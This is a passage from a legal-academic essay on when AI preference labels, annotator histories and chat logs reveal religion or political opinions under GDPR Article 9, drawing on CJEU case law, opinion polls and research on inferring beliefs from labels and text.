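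Detailed guidelines do not remove personal judgment altogether. Röttger and colleagues note that no rulebook covers every case, and that annotators must rely on their own views where the rules run out. The uncovered cases are often contentious. Most projects also keep no record of which rule an annotator applied, so nobody can later tell a rule-based label from a personal one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label, which would supply that record. A label filed under "do not take sides on assisted dying" would be fairly good evidence that the choice came from the developer. Refusals to label could reveal more about an annotator's views than completed labels do, for example if the annotator skips every item for which the rulebook favours access to abortion.

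### Five questions, from manners to tax

The table applies the two readings to questions a developer might ask annotators, assuming the annotators give their own views and the labels are personal data.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more polite? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Should you divert the trolley? | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Covered only if the record shows a settled ethical outlook | "Yes" probably covered, "no" doubtful |
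| Is abortion wrong? | Not covered by itself | Covered |
| Which party's tax plan is fairer? | Covered as a political opinion | Covered as a political opinion |

A judgment about politeness resembles the aesthetic preferences that the CJEU held to be outside the equality directive. It could become sensitive when the manners themselves are in dispute, for example if one answer ignores the pronouns a user has asked for.

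In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case to separate people who judge an act by its outcome from people who think some acts are wrong whatever the outcome. An answer to it is a weak candidate for legal protection, even though it is the most likely of the five questions to come up in a philosophy seminar. Killing is a weighty subject, but an annotator may never have thought about the dilemma and may have no firm view on it, so a click on "do not divert" may record only a guess. The result could be different if the annotator also wrote a reason that expressed a conviction, such as "It is always wrong to kill an innocent person."

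The two possible answers about meat reveal different things. An annotator who calls eating meat wrong expresses the kind of ethical view that the Strasbourg court accepted in 2026, though a single click is much weaker evidence of conviction than 16 years of veganism. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with it may never have considered the matter. Burton made a similar point in *Grainger*, holding that protecting a belief in climate change did not make the absence of that belief a philosophical belief. This difference is awkward for a developer, who has to decide how to treat the question before knowing which answer people will give.

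The narrow reading is difficult to maintain for abortion, because the Strasbourg guide lists opposition to abortion as a philosophical conviction in its own right. Support for access to abortion can rest on an equally serious view about bodily autonomy, so there is little reason to treat it differently. If the question is whether abortion should be legal, the answer is also a view on what the law should be, and the developer would need a very narrow definition of "political" to keep it outside Article 9.

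The tax question is the least philosophical of the five and the most clearly covered. Burton thought support for a party would surely not count as a philosophical belief, but the GDPR also covers political opinions, and a preference between two parties' policies is a political opinion on any ordinary meaning of the words. Removing the party names would help only a little if annotators could still recognise the plans. Asking which plan takes less money from the poorest tenth of households would help more, because annotators could answer from the figures without saying what they think is fair.

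## When does data that only hints at a belief count as sensitive?

A preference label rarely states a belief. If annotator A-20417 chose answer B, the annotator's religion or views on assisted dying can only be inferred from that choice. Lawyers use the term "inferred sensitive data" for data that allows someone to deduce a sensitive fact it doesn't state. The CJEU has held several times since 2022 that Article 9 can apply to such data. In those judgments, which mostly concern health and sexual orientation, the court did not specify how strong a hint has to be before the ban applies.

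### A partner's name

The CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. The state ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, and it alleged that OT had not filed one. A Lithuanian court asked whether publishing the partner's name would count as processing special category data. A name is not sensitive in itself, but next to the declarant's name it will usually show whether the declarant lives with a man or a woman.

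Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions and beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The advocate general in the case, who advises the court before it rules, observed that "revealing" fits facts that someone has to deduce, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The court declined to treat the categories differently, because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health and because the regulation is meant to ensure a high level of protection. It therefore held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

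The article covers data "revealing" beliefs and political opinions, and even a literal reading of that word allows for deduction. The argument for covering inferred beliefs is therefore, if anything, stronger than the one the court accepted for sexual orientation. The court mentioned only sexual orientation in its formal answer, although it had also been asked about political opinions and trade union membership. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* called the judgment a very broad interpretation that was likely to affect organisations well beyond the case.

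The court in OT did not settle how probable an inference must be. A partner's name makes the inference about sexual orientation close to certain, so the court had no reason to consider weaker evidence. It also did not discuss separately whether the controller's purpose matters, but the article applied even though the ethics commission wanted to expose conflicts of interest and was not trying to learn anyone's sexual orientation.

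### Visits to websites, and what the controller wants to know

The CJEU dealt with purpose directly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which arose from the German competition authority's action against Facebook's terms of use. Facebook's operator used cookies and tools embedded in other companies' sites to collect data on which websites and apps its users visited, and sometimes to collect what they typed when they registered or placed an order. It linked all this to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked whether this was processing of special category data when the site, such as that of a church or a political party, related to one of the Article 9 categories.

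The CJEU held that data about a user's website visits counts as sensitive if it allows sensitive information to be revealed about the user or anyone else. In some cases, a visit alone might be enough, even if the user typed nothing. The court added that the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information. It reasoned that the ban exists because such processing creates significant risks for people, so it applies whatever purpose the controller states.

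This removes a developer's most natural defence, that it only wants to know which answer is better and does not care what its annotators believe. It also does not help the developer if the file gives a false impression of an annotator's beliefs. For example, an annotator who chose B because the instructions required it may look like an opponent of assisted dying.

It is also difficult to protect people whom annotators mention. For example, an annotator might explain a choice by writing that her brother is a priest and would be horrified by answer A. She would then be revealing the religion of someone who has never heard of the project.

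The court left the German judges to decide whether the data Facebook collected "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, alone or when linked to users' accounts. Barczentewicz complains in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the court gave little guidance on when data reveal such information. People may visit a political party's website because they support the party, oppose it or are researching it for an essay, and the court did not explain how to weigh these possibilities.

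Meta also contains a rule about mixed datasets. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive, unless an Article 9(2) exception applies. This rule can be severe for free text and stored conversations, but it is easier to satisfy for a table with separate columns.

### A medicine that may be for someone else

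A year later, in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU considered an inference that might well be wrong. A German pharmacist had been selling non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell through Amazon since 2017. A competing pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to the processing of their health data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether an order consisting of a name, a delivery address and the product details was health data.

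Advocate General Szpunar advised the court that the data was not health data (Fratini, 2024). According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a commentary by the German law firm Härting, he wanted courts to consider the content of the data and all the circumstances of the processing, and to ask whether these supported a conclusion about someone's health with a certain degree of certainty. He noted that people often buy such medicines to keep in the cupboard or for someone else.

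The CJEU disagreed. An order connects an identifiable person with a product that has known medical uses, so someone can deduce information about health from it. This holds even if the medicine is intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". The court also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, because that would conflict with the aim of a high level of protection.

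The uncertainty that the court dismissed in Lindenapotheke was about whose health the order revealed. That hardly mattered, because Article 9 protects whoever the medicine was for. The link between the product and someone's health was fairly strong, since people generally buy a medicine for the condition it treats. The judgment therefore does not establish that any probable inference is enough. The court did not say how low the probability could go, so a developer cannot derive a percentage from the judgment, or even a rough standard such as "more likely than not".

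### When the hint is too weak

In *NADA Austria and Others*, decided on 14 July 2026, the CJEU showed that there is a lower limit to what counts as sensitive data. Austrian bodies had banned four athletes from competition for breaking anti-doping rules. Austrian law required publication of their names, their sport, the violation and the length of the ban, and one of the bodies also named the prohibited substance in its press releases. The athletes argued, among other things, that the published information was health data.

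The court repeated the test from its earlier judgments, that data is sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information by combining or comparing it with other data, but applied it with some restraint. In principle, a notice that does not mention the substance reveals nothing about health. Even the name of a substance found in an athlete's body is "generally insufficient". The name can become health data when combined with other information, for example if the athlete takes the substance because of a specific medical condition but has not applied for permission to use it as treatment. The court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the press releases contained such a combination.

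Under the court's judgments, ordering a medicine reveals something about a person's health, but having a drug in one's blood generally does not. The most likely explanation is that the two facts usually have different causes. People buy medicines because someone is ill or might become ill, whereas athletes caught doping have usually taken the drug to perform better. The court did not put it this way, but if this is the right way to reconcile the judgments, a merely possible inference is not enough. The data must support the sensitive conclusion more strongly than a harmless one.

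NADA Austria is useful to developers for that reason. A preference for answer B also has harmless explanations, such as the answer's tone or the developer's guidelines. However, the case concerned health, and the court specifically said that a hint too weak to be sensitive by itself can become sensitive when combined with other information about the same person. Preference datasets often contain a lot of such information.

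### Politics calculated from averages

Austrian courts have dealt with inferred political opinions in a dispute over Österreichische Post, the national postal company, which also sold addresses to advertisers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's decision Ro 2021/04/0007 (2021), from Austria's highest administrative court, describes the method. In 2017 the company began trying to estimate the party affinities of the entire Austrian population. Polling institutes asked anonymous respondents about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. The company then sorted the population into marketing groups with similar characteristics. It used the polls and regional election results to estimate each group's interest in advertising from five parties, and gave every member the group's rating. A customer might see a person's affinity to a party listed as "very low",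 "low", "high" or "very high" next to their name, address and date of birth.

The people in the file had not consented, and their ratings did not depend on anything they had done. The Austrian data protection authority still decided in February 2019 that Österreichische Post was processing political opinions, according to the EDPB's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019). The company objected that an estimate of a person's interest in advertising, drawn from averages, was not that person's political opinion.

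Austria's Federal Administrative Court rejected the argument in November 2020. It concluded that a presumed political opinion can cause the kind of harm Article 9 is meant to prevent, just as a real one can. Someone linked to the wrong party can still suffer discrimination. The court also thought the ratings revealed more together, because a high rating for one party next to low ratings for the rest suggests whom a person might vote for. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof dismissed the company's appeal in December 2021, which left in place an order to stop using party affinities for address trading and direct marketing without consent.

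The fine, which the authority imposed in October 2019, took longer to settle. The Federal Administrative Court cancelled it in 2020, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post*. It was later reinstated, and the highest court then cut it from €16 million to €13 million but confirmed that the affinities were special category data, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*.

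Österreichische Post set out to produce and sell political ratings, which makes its case easier than that of a developer who collects labels for another reason. But some developers also estimate which annotators are conservative and which are progressive, in order to balance a panel or train separate reward models for different groups. Their purpose is more respectable, but the practice is similar, and their evidence is better because it comes from the annotators' own choices. If a developer stores an estimate next to an annotator identifier that it can link to a person, it will be hard to argue that the estimate reveals no political opinion.

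### What the data could reveal, or what it is for

Article 9 has two broad readings. Under the first, whether data is sensitive depends on what someone could deduce from it. Under the second, it depends on the context, including who holds the data, what they use it for and how likely anyone is to draw the sensitive conclusion. Szpunar proposed a version of the second reading in the pharmacy case, but the CJEU has clearly preferred the first.

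One good reason for that preference is that data often outlives the purpose it was collected for. A developer may have no interest in its annotators' views on abortion, but a company that buys the developer, or a hacker who copies the files, may have a strong one. Another is that a stated purpose is easy to write and hard for a regulator to check. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a scholarly comment on the pharmacy judgment, describes the ruling as a noteworthy advance in protecting the people whose data companies hold.

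Critics usually object that this reading makes almost everything sensitive. Härting notes that an order for gluten-free food suggests an intolerance, one for glasses suggests poor eyesight, and one for a politician's biography might suggest the reader's politics. If Article 9 covers all these orders, an online shop will often need explicit consent as well as a contract of sale, and the customer can withdraw that consent at any time. The firm doubts that this protects anyone. It points out that the rule can even lead shops to collect more data, because a parent who buys medicine for a child may have to name the child to deal with the consent.

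This objection applies strongly to preference data. Disliking preachy answers, preferring formal language or giving low ratings to jokes about the police might correlate with politics to some extent. If a correlation were enough to make data sensitive, a developer would need an Article 9 exception even to collect preferences about formatting.

I would not expect a court to go that far — the case law already contains two limits.

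In Meta, the court required that the data "actually allow" the sensitive information to be revealed, and in NADA Austria it found that the name of a substance usually doesn't reveal enough. Both limits make some context relevant, such as the reasons people take a banned substance or choose a shorter answer, because those reasons affect what the data reveals about them. The controller's motives remain irrelevant to whether Article 9 applies because they don't change what the data reveals.

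How directly data reveals a belief can also matter after the data has been classed as sensitive, when a court assesses the safeguards. On 29 April 2026, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on an envelope that a Lutheran parish had sent to its members before a church election (PPC Land, *Finland's top court rules church envelope did not breach GDPR*). The envelope showed the recipient's name and address and the name of the church, so anyone who handled it could guess that the recipient was a member. The court held that membership was special category data because it allows conclusions about someone's religious beliefs, if only with a degree of probability. But it considered membership less sensitive than a direct statement of belief, took that into account when assessing whether the parish's safeguards were adequate, and ruled in the parish's favour.

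This approach answers part of the objection, since data that only weakly hints at a belief can fall under Article 9 and still need lighter safeguards. But it helps only a controller that already qualifies for an exception. The parish could rely on the exception for religious bodies that process data about their own members, but a commercial AI developer could not.

The Commission considered a simpler solution in an early version of the Digital Omnibus, which would have limited the protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. It dropped this limit before publishing the proposal in November 2025, although PPC Land presents the limit as part of the proposal. With the limit, the ban would still have covered a religion column in a preference dataset, but not most labels, and perhaps not even whole histories of labels.

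### How likely is likely enough?

Since the court has given no figure, it helps to see how quickly weak hints add up. Suppose that 30% of a panel oppose assisted dying on principle. Faced with a pair of answers like the one A-20417 saw, these people choose the cautious answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time, for reasons of style or because they are undecided. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the standard one for updating a probability on new evidence. After n cautious choices, the odds that an annotator opposes assisted dying on principle are

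odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.35)ⁿ

One cautious choice raises the probability from 30% to about 49%. Two raise it to 69%, three to 84% and five to 96%. The formula assumes that the choices are independent once the annotator's belief is known. Real choices are not, because an annotator who likes short answers will keep preferring them. Real evidence would therefore usually build up more slowly. Even so, while one label is not enough to infer the belief responsibly, a dozen may allow a fairly safe inference.

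The example also suggests that probability alone would make a poor legal test. If 95% of a panel opposed assisted dying, guessing that any given member opposed it would be right 95% of the time before that person had labelled anything, so the label would add very little. It seems more sensible to ask how much a person's data changes what one could already guess about them. This also fits the EDPB's distinction between a general statement about what people like and information about an individual. No CJEU judgment discussed here adopts this test, though the result in NADA Austria is compatible with it.

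### One label, a full history and a religion column

A single label from A-20417, "B, much better" with nothing else, could suggest that the annotator opposes assisted dying, which may itself be a philosophical belief or a political opinion. It could also suggest that the annotator is religious, but this inference is weaker because it depends on the first being right and on religious people being much more likely to hold that view. Under the reasoning in NADA Austria, the label alone probably reveals neither well enough to count as sensitive, because it has too many ordinary explanations.

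If a task asks "Which answer do you agree with?", a click comes close to a statement of opinion, because the question rules out most other reasons for the choice. A written reason such as "Life isn't ours to end" also comes close, since it would be difficult to explain as a comment on style.

An annotator's full history can reveal more than a single label. In Meta, the court told the national judges to consider what the data reveals when linked to a user's account, and an annotator identifier makes the same kind of link. In OT, when it assessed how serious the publication of the declarations was, the court noted that combining data can produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life. A developer therefore can't defend a history of two hundred labels on abortion, euthanasia, migration and blasphemy by showing that each label is ambiguous. Such a history will probably fall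 under Article 9 if the developer or someone else can identify the annotator, though a history of labels on spreadsheet formulas will not.

There is no obvious moment when a participant's answer history becomes sensitive. It contains almost nothing on the first morning but may reveal a worldview by the end of the month. The developer cannot sensibly wait until a history becomes sensitive to look for an exception, because the ban covers collection as well as later use. But the developer knows in advance which questions it will ask and roughly how many each person will answer, so it can judge before the project starts whether the histories are likely to become sensitive.

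The religion column is the easiest of the three to classify. "Catholic" is a religious affiliation, and after the Finnish ruling it makes little difference whether the annotator goes to mass or ticked the box out of habit. The column is sensitive from the first row, and the developer needs an exception for it even if all the labels are about an unrelated topic, such as spreadsheets.

Whether the column also makes the rest of the file sensitive depends on how the developer collected it. The whole-dataset rule in Meta applies when the controller cannot separate the items at the time of collection. A religion question on its own form is easy to separate, so the developer can keep the answers apart or not ask for them, and the labels are then sensitive only if they reveal something sensitive themselves. Reasons written in a text box are harder to separate because one annotator may complain about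 grammar and another may quote scripture, and the developer cannot tell which until it has collected both. Härting mentions free-text fields as a source of sensitive data that companies receive without asking for it.

Deleting the religion column later may not solve the problem either. If 500 of 2,000 annotators have stated their religion, the developer can learn which choices correlate with each religion and use that to estimate the religion of the other 1,500. Österreichische Post did much the same when it used poll respondents' answers to infer those of people it had never asked. A developer that stores such estimates is again recording people's religion and will need an exception for that data too.

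## How much do moral judgments reveal about religion and politics?

The percentages in the assisted dying calculation were invented, but pollsters have asked thousands of people similar questions and also recorded their politics and religion. These surveys show which moral judgments are closely linked to a person's politics or religion and which are barely linked at all. They cannot settle the legal question, because the CJEU has not set a percentage at which an inference becomes sensitive data.

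### One answer at a time

*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports on two Pew Research Center surveys from spring 2025, one of 3,605 American adults and one of 8,937. Participants said whether each of 15 behaviours was morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards the party, who chose "morally wrong". The last column, calculated from those shares, gives the probability that someone who calls the behaviour wrong supports the party named, assuming a panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

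| Behaviour | Republicans | Democrats | Estimate after "morally wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having an abortion | 71% | 24% | 75% Republican |
| Homosexuality | 59% | 20% | 75% Republican |
| The death penalty | 20% | 48% | 71% Democrat |
| Being extremely rich | 7% | 29% | 81% Democrat |
| Using contraceptives | 9% | 7% | 56% Republican |
| Married people having an affair | 93% | 88% | 51% Republican |

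Knowing a person's answer to one question about abortion raises the accuracy of a guess about their religion or politics from 50% to about 75%. Accuracy stays at about 50% if the question is about extramarital affairs, because nearly everyone disapproves of them. The figure for contraceptives is uncertain, since rounding alone could change it by a few percentage points.

An unusual answer to a question tends to reveal more about a person than a common one, sometimes much more. Calling extreme wealth wrong is the most revealing answer in the table, but most people in both parties don't call it wrong, and someone who doesn't is only about 57% likely to be a Republican.

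Religious groups differ even more at the extremes. 78% of White evangelical Protestants called abortion wrong, compared with 11% of atheists. So did 59% of all Christians and 23% of people with no religious affiliation. On a panel split evenly between Christians and unaffiliated people, calling abortion wrong would raise the probability that someone is Christian from 50% to 72%. It would help very little in distinguishing Protestants from Catholics, because 60% of Protestants and 55% of Catholics gave that answer.

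A moral question on which the parties barely differ can still distinguish believers from atheists. Fewer than 1% of atheists called contraceptives wrong, compared with 13% of Catholics. Someone who calls them wrong is therefore very unlikely to be an atheist but may still have no religion, since 10% of people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" also called them wrong.

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, based on a May 2026 poll, shows a similar spread across 20 behaviours. Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion, and the gap was the same for changing one's gender. The death penalty was acceptable to 76% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). The parties barely differed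 on cloning animals, which 27% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans accepted, according to Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026).

Doctor-assisted suicide, the subject of annotator A-20417's label, fell in between. Gallup puts it in a group of behaviours with party gaps of 24 to 38 points, and Americans were almost evenly split on it. With an even split, a 24-point gap would mean that roughly 62% of one party and 38% of the other find it acceptable, so a single answer is a weak clue to someone's party.

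All these people were stating their own views to a pollster, so a preference label on the same subject will usually reveal less.

### Outside the United States

American politics is unusually divided over sex and family life, and the annotators the GDPR protects often live outside the United States. Most of the international evidence comes from research based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how much weight someone gives each concern, then compare the scores with where that person places themselves politically.

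*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues) pooled research up to 2017, most of it American or from international samples. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) combined 175 samples from outside the United States, with 96,851 participants. In these samples, conservatism correlated at −0.15 with care, −0.24 with fairness, 0.28 with loyalty, 0.39 with authority and 0.36 with purity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

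A correlation of 0.39 is fairly large for psychology but not much use for classifying individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median on authority has about a 63% chance of being more conservative than the median person. Someone who scores above the median on care has a 55% chance of being less conservative than the median person. Each score combines answers to several questions, so a single answer would normally reveal less.

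The links behind these averages also vary widely between samples. Castilla-Estévez found stronger links in individualistic countries and weaker ones in countries with more traditional values. The earlier meta-analysis found a wider moral gap between left and right in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries it compared, so the American poll figures probably overstate what the same answers would reveal about a European's politics. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) have published a plan to test a revised questionnaire on about 1,200 Germans, including its links with ideology and religiosity, in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, but they have not yet published results.

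However, questionnaires may understate the link. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* found that participants' choices between moral concerns explained more of the variation in political attitudes than questionnaire ratings of each concern did. This finding is more relevant to preference data because preference labels are also choices, although annotators usually choose between answers that differ in many ways besides their morals.

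For religion, the broadest recent comparison is the Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), which covers 25 countries. People who said religion was very important in their lives were more likely to judge the surveyed behaviours wrong, according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*. The National Catholic Reporter says Pew also compared Catholics with Protestants in 13 countries and found similar views on most issues except homosexuality.

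The same moral judgment can reveal more about a person's religion in one country than in another. Most people without a religion in Brazil and South Africa called abortion wrong, but only about one in ten Europeans without a religion did. If only 30% of religious Europeans called it wrong, that answer would still be three times as common among them as among Europeans without a religion. Recording a person's country may look harmless, but it can make it much easier to infer their religion from a moral judgment.

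### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is the best-known attempt to collect moral preferences for machines, and its results suggest that moral judgments support only weak inferences about religion and politics. The website shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the victims' age, whether they were human or animal, and whether they were crossing legally.

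After a session, visitors could fill in a survey, and 492,921 people gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. The researchers tested whether these six traits predicted the choices and found "no sizable impact" on any of the nine preferences. No trait reversed a preference. For example, the most conservative and the most progressive quarter of respondents both preferred to spare the young, as did the most and the least religious.

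That second finding matters more for policy than for privacy, because two groups can lean the same way and still differ enough to tell apart. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 65% of the second would spare the young. A person who would spare the old is then 64% likely to come from the second group.

The size of the effects is unclear. In one of the largest, people whose religiosity was one standard deviation higher were more inclined to spare humans over pets, by 0.09% according to the published article. An effect that small would be useless for guessing anyone's religion. But the regressions predict a yes-or-no choice, and a coefficient of 0.09 in such a regression normally means nine percentage points, which is a hundred times as large. People one standard deviation above the average would then differ by 18 points from people one standard deviation below it.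 The accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it gives the religiosity figure without a unit.

The manuscript also lists religiosity effects of similar size on three other preferences. More religious people were less inclined to spare pedestrians crossing legally (0.08) and fit people (0.06), and more inclined to spare pedestrians over passengers (0.06). If the larger reading is right, someone's choices could reveal a little about their religiosity. However, Awad and colleagues urge caution with the results on politics and religion. Participants answered the survey after the dilemmas, so their choices may have influenced how they described their views. They were also mostly young, male and college-educated.

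Country averages showed clearer patterns. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its choices tended to differ too, with a correlation of 0.49. A country's average can be distinctive even though a single citizen's 13 answers are not, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual noise.

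The released data nevertheless includes some users' own statements of their political and religious views, so nobody needs to infer those users' beliefs from their answers to the dilemmas. The researchers published individual records under anonymised identifiers. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes a version with about 11.2 million answers, or about 24 per person, from 463,675 users who had placed themselves on scales from conservative to progressive and from non-religious to religious.

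### From one label to fifty

The assisted-dying example stopped at five labels, but an annotator may give many more. The following figures are again an illustration, not data. Suppose a panel contains two equally common groups, and on every question 60% of the first group and 40% of the second agree. Each "agree" multiplies the odds that an annotator belongs to the first group by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each "disagree" divides them by 1.5. If k of an annotator's n labels are "agree", the odds are

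odds = 1.5ᵏ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ = 1.5²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

One "agree" moves the estimate from 50% to 60%. Twelve agreements out of twenty give odds of 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, or 84%. Thirty out of fifty give 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, or 98%. The annotator agreed 60% of the time in both cases, but the odds depend on how many more times they agreed than disagreed, which rose from four to ten.

Those totals are for an average member of the first group, and real people vary. Assigning each annotator to a group by the majority of their labels, with a coin toss for ties, would be right about 81% of the time after twenty labels and 92% after fifty. The method also depends on how much the groups differ. If they split 51% to 49%, fifty labels from an average member would leave the estimate at 51%.

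Like the assisted-dying calculation, this one assumes independent answers. If the answers to any two questions instead had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the evidence in n labels would shrink by a factor of roughly 1 + 0.1(n − 1), or 5.9 for fifty labels. The odds would then fall from 58 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the estimate from 98% to 67%, though an analyst who ignored the correlation would still report 98%. Collecting more labels of the same kind would hardly help, because the estimate for an average member would never get much above 69%.

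The subject of the labels also matters. If all fifty concern abortion, they may add little about the annotator's party, but they will show quite firmly what the annotator thinks about abortion, and that view may itself be protected. Questions on several subjects generally reveal more about someone's wider outlook. In the Pew figures, someone who called abortion and homosexuality wrong but not the death penalty would be about 93% likely to be a Republican if the three answers were independent. They probably aren't, because religion influences more than one of them, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

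Knowing which labels came from the same annotator therefore matters more than any single label. Fifty labels with no annotator identifier give only fifty separate guesses, each with a 60% chance of being right, about people who may or may not be the same. If an identifier ties all fifty to one person, together they may come close to revealing that person's religion or politics. Random noise in the labels would bring each ratio closer to 1, though enough labels from the same person can partly make up for it.

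### What researchers have learned from annotators' labels

Most research on annotators uses people's traits to predict their labels, rather than the reverse. This is still informative because the relationship works both ways. If someone's age doesn't help predict a label, for example, the label doesn't help predict their age.

By that logic, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) is fairly reassuring. It fine-tuned language models to predict how individual annotators would rate texts, and found that an annotator's identifier helped much more than their age, gender, race and education. Those traits helped when an annotator's combination of them was unique, but not consistently when many annotators shared it. The models were probably using the unique combinations to identify individuals and had learned little about how the groups differ. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) also argues that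 the differences between annotators go well beyond their demographics. Neither result rules out inferring an annotator's religion or politics, which may be more closely tied to moral judgments than age or education is.

Some results suggest that labels do reveal something about an annotator's background. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) used eight public datasets to learn a numerical representation of each annotator from their labels. The representations formed clusters, and the most common demographic features differed between clusters. The paper argues that its method protects annotators' privacy because it does not rely on demographic features. This is not very convincing, since a developer could infer something about an annotator's background from their cluster without asking.

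Replacing demographic questions with milder ones may not prevent the answers from revealing annotators' demographics. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) recommends asking annotators about their online preferences, as a less invasive way to predict their ratings. But *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that seemingly innocuous survey answers could predict annotators' demographics well above chance, especially race and gender. The predictions came from the survey answers, not the labels, but many preference datasets include both.

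Annotator identifiers raise a privacy concern because they help models learn individual preferences. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* shows that one model can do this for 5,002 annotators. Trained on moral preference data, such a model could estimate someone's view on abortion from their answers to other questions. Article 9 may cover that estimate even if the model never classifies the person as religious or conservative.

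### Inferring politics from text

An analyst can infer much more from written reasons than from clicks. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of whether pretrained language models can infer personal attributes from text. It found that the models could infer facts such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues, and that the usual defences, including software that anonymises text, did not work well.

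*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes two later studies that looked beyond ordinary text. One recovered private information from the memory of AI agents by querying the agents. The other examined how the skills that agents learn can retain sensitive details from earlier interactions.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of political beliefs. The researchers asked two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to guess people's party from what they had written. The sample included 3,511 Debate.org users who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers judged from their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be about 0.5 here for random guessing.

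On a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 for Debate.org and 0.62 for Reddit, only a little better than chance. The score rose when the researchers combined several texts by the same person and counted only the model's most confident guesses. For Reddit posts on topics other than politics, it rose from 0.61 for single texts to 0.80 for each user's combined texts. The gain on Debate.org was smaller, to a final score of 0.69. These results from real people show the same effect as the illustration, in that a person's combined texts revealed more than a single text.

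The subject of the arguments made a large difference. GPT-4o reached 0.74 from Debate.org arguments about religion alone and 0.75 from arguments about politics. Arguments about science and health gave about 0.70 and 0.69, while those about sport, music, fashion and films gave less. Largely the same subjects were revealing for both models, so the differences probably come from the subjects rather than a quirk of one model.

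The Reddit score may overstate how well a model could identify the average annotator's politics. The researchers chose users whom fellow partisans had consistently upvoted, and such committed partisans should be easier to identify. Choosing between two American parties is also easier than choosing among eight in a European system. On the other hand, both models date from 2024, and current ones are considerably more capable.

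If a developer removed the written reasons and kept only the choices, the file would still contain text, because every choice points to an answer that the annotator preferred. Someone could give a language model the fifty answers A-20417 picked and ask what sort of person would pick them. Lee and colleagues tested only text that people had written themselves. An answer someone merely preferred is weaker evidence, but it may still be strong enough to matter when the subject is assisted dying, abortion or blasphemy.

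## What changes when the data is a chat log?

A developer that commissions preference labels chooses the questions, so it can avoid sensitive topics such as abortion. In a chat log, users choose the subject, and nobody screens their messages before the company receives them. People mention their faith, health or politics while asking for help with something else, and they describe relatives and colleagues who don't know the conversation took place. Chat logs can therefore contain explicit statements of sensitive information that could usually only be inferred from a label.

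### What people tell chatbots

The first large public collections came from researchers who offered free access to chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations by 210,479 users, who could chat without registering and compare two anonymous models side by side. Users agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the website's terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations with identifying information but kept unsafe ones for others to study.

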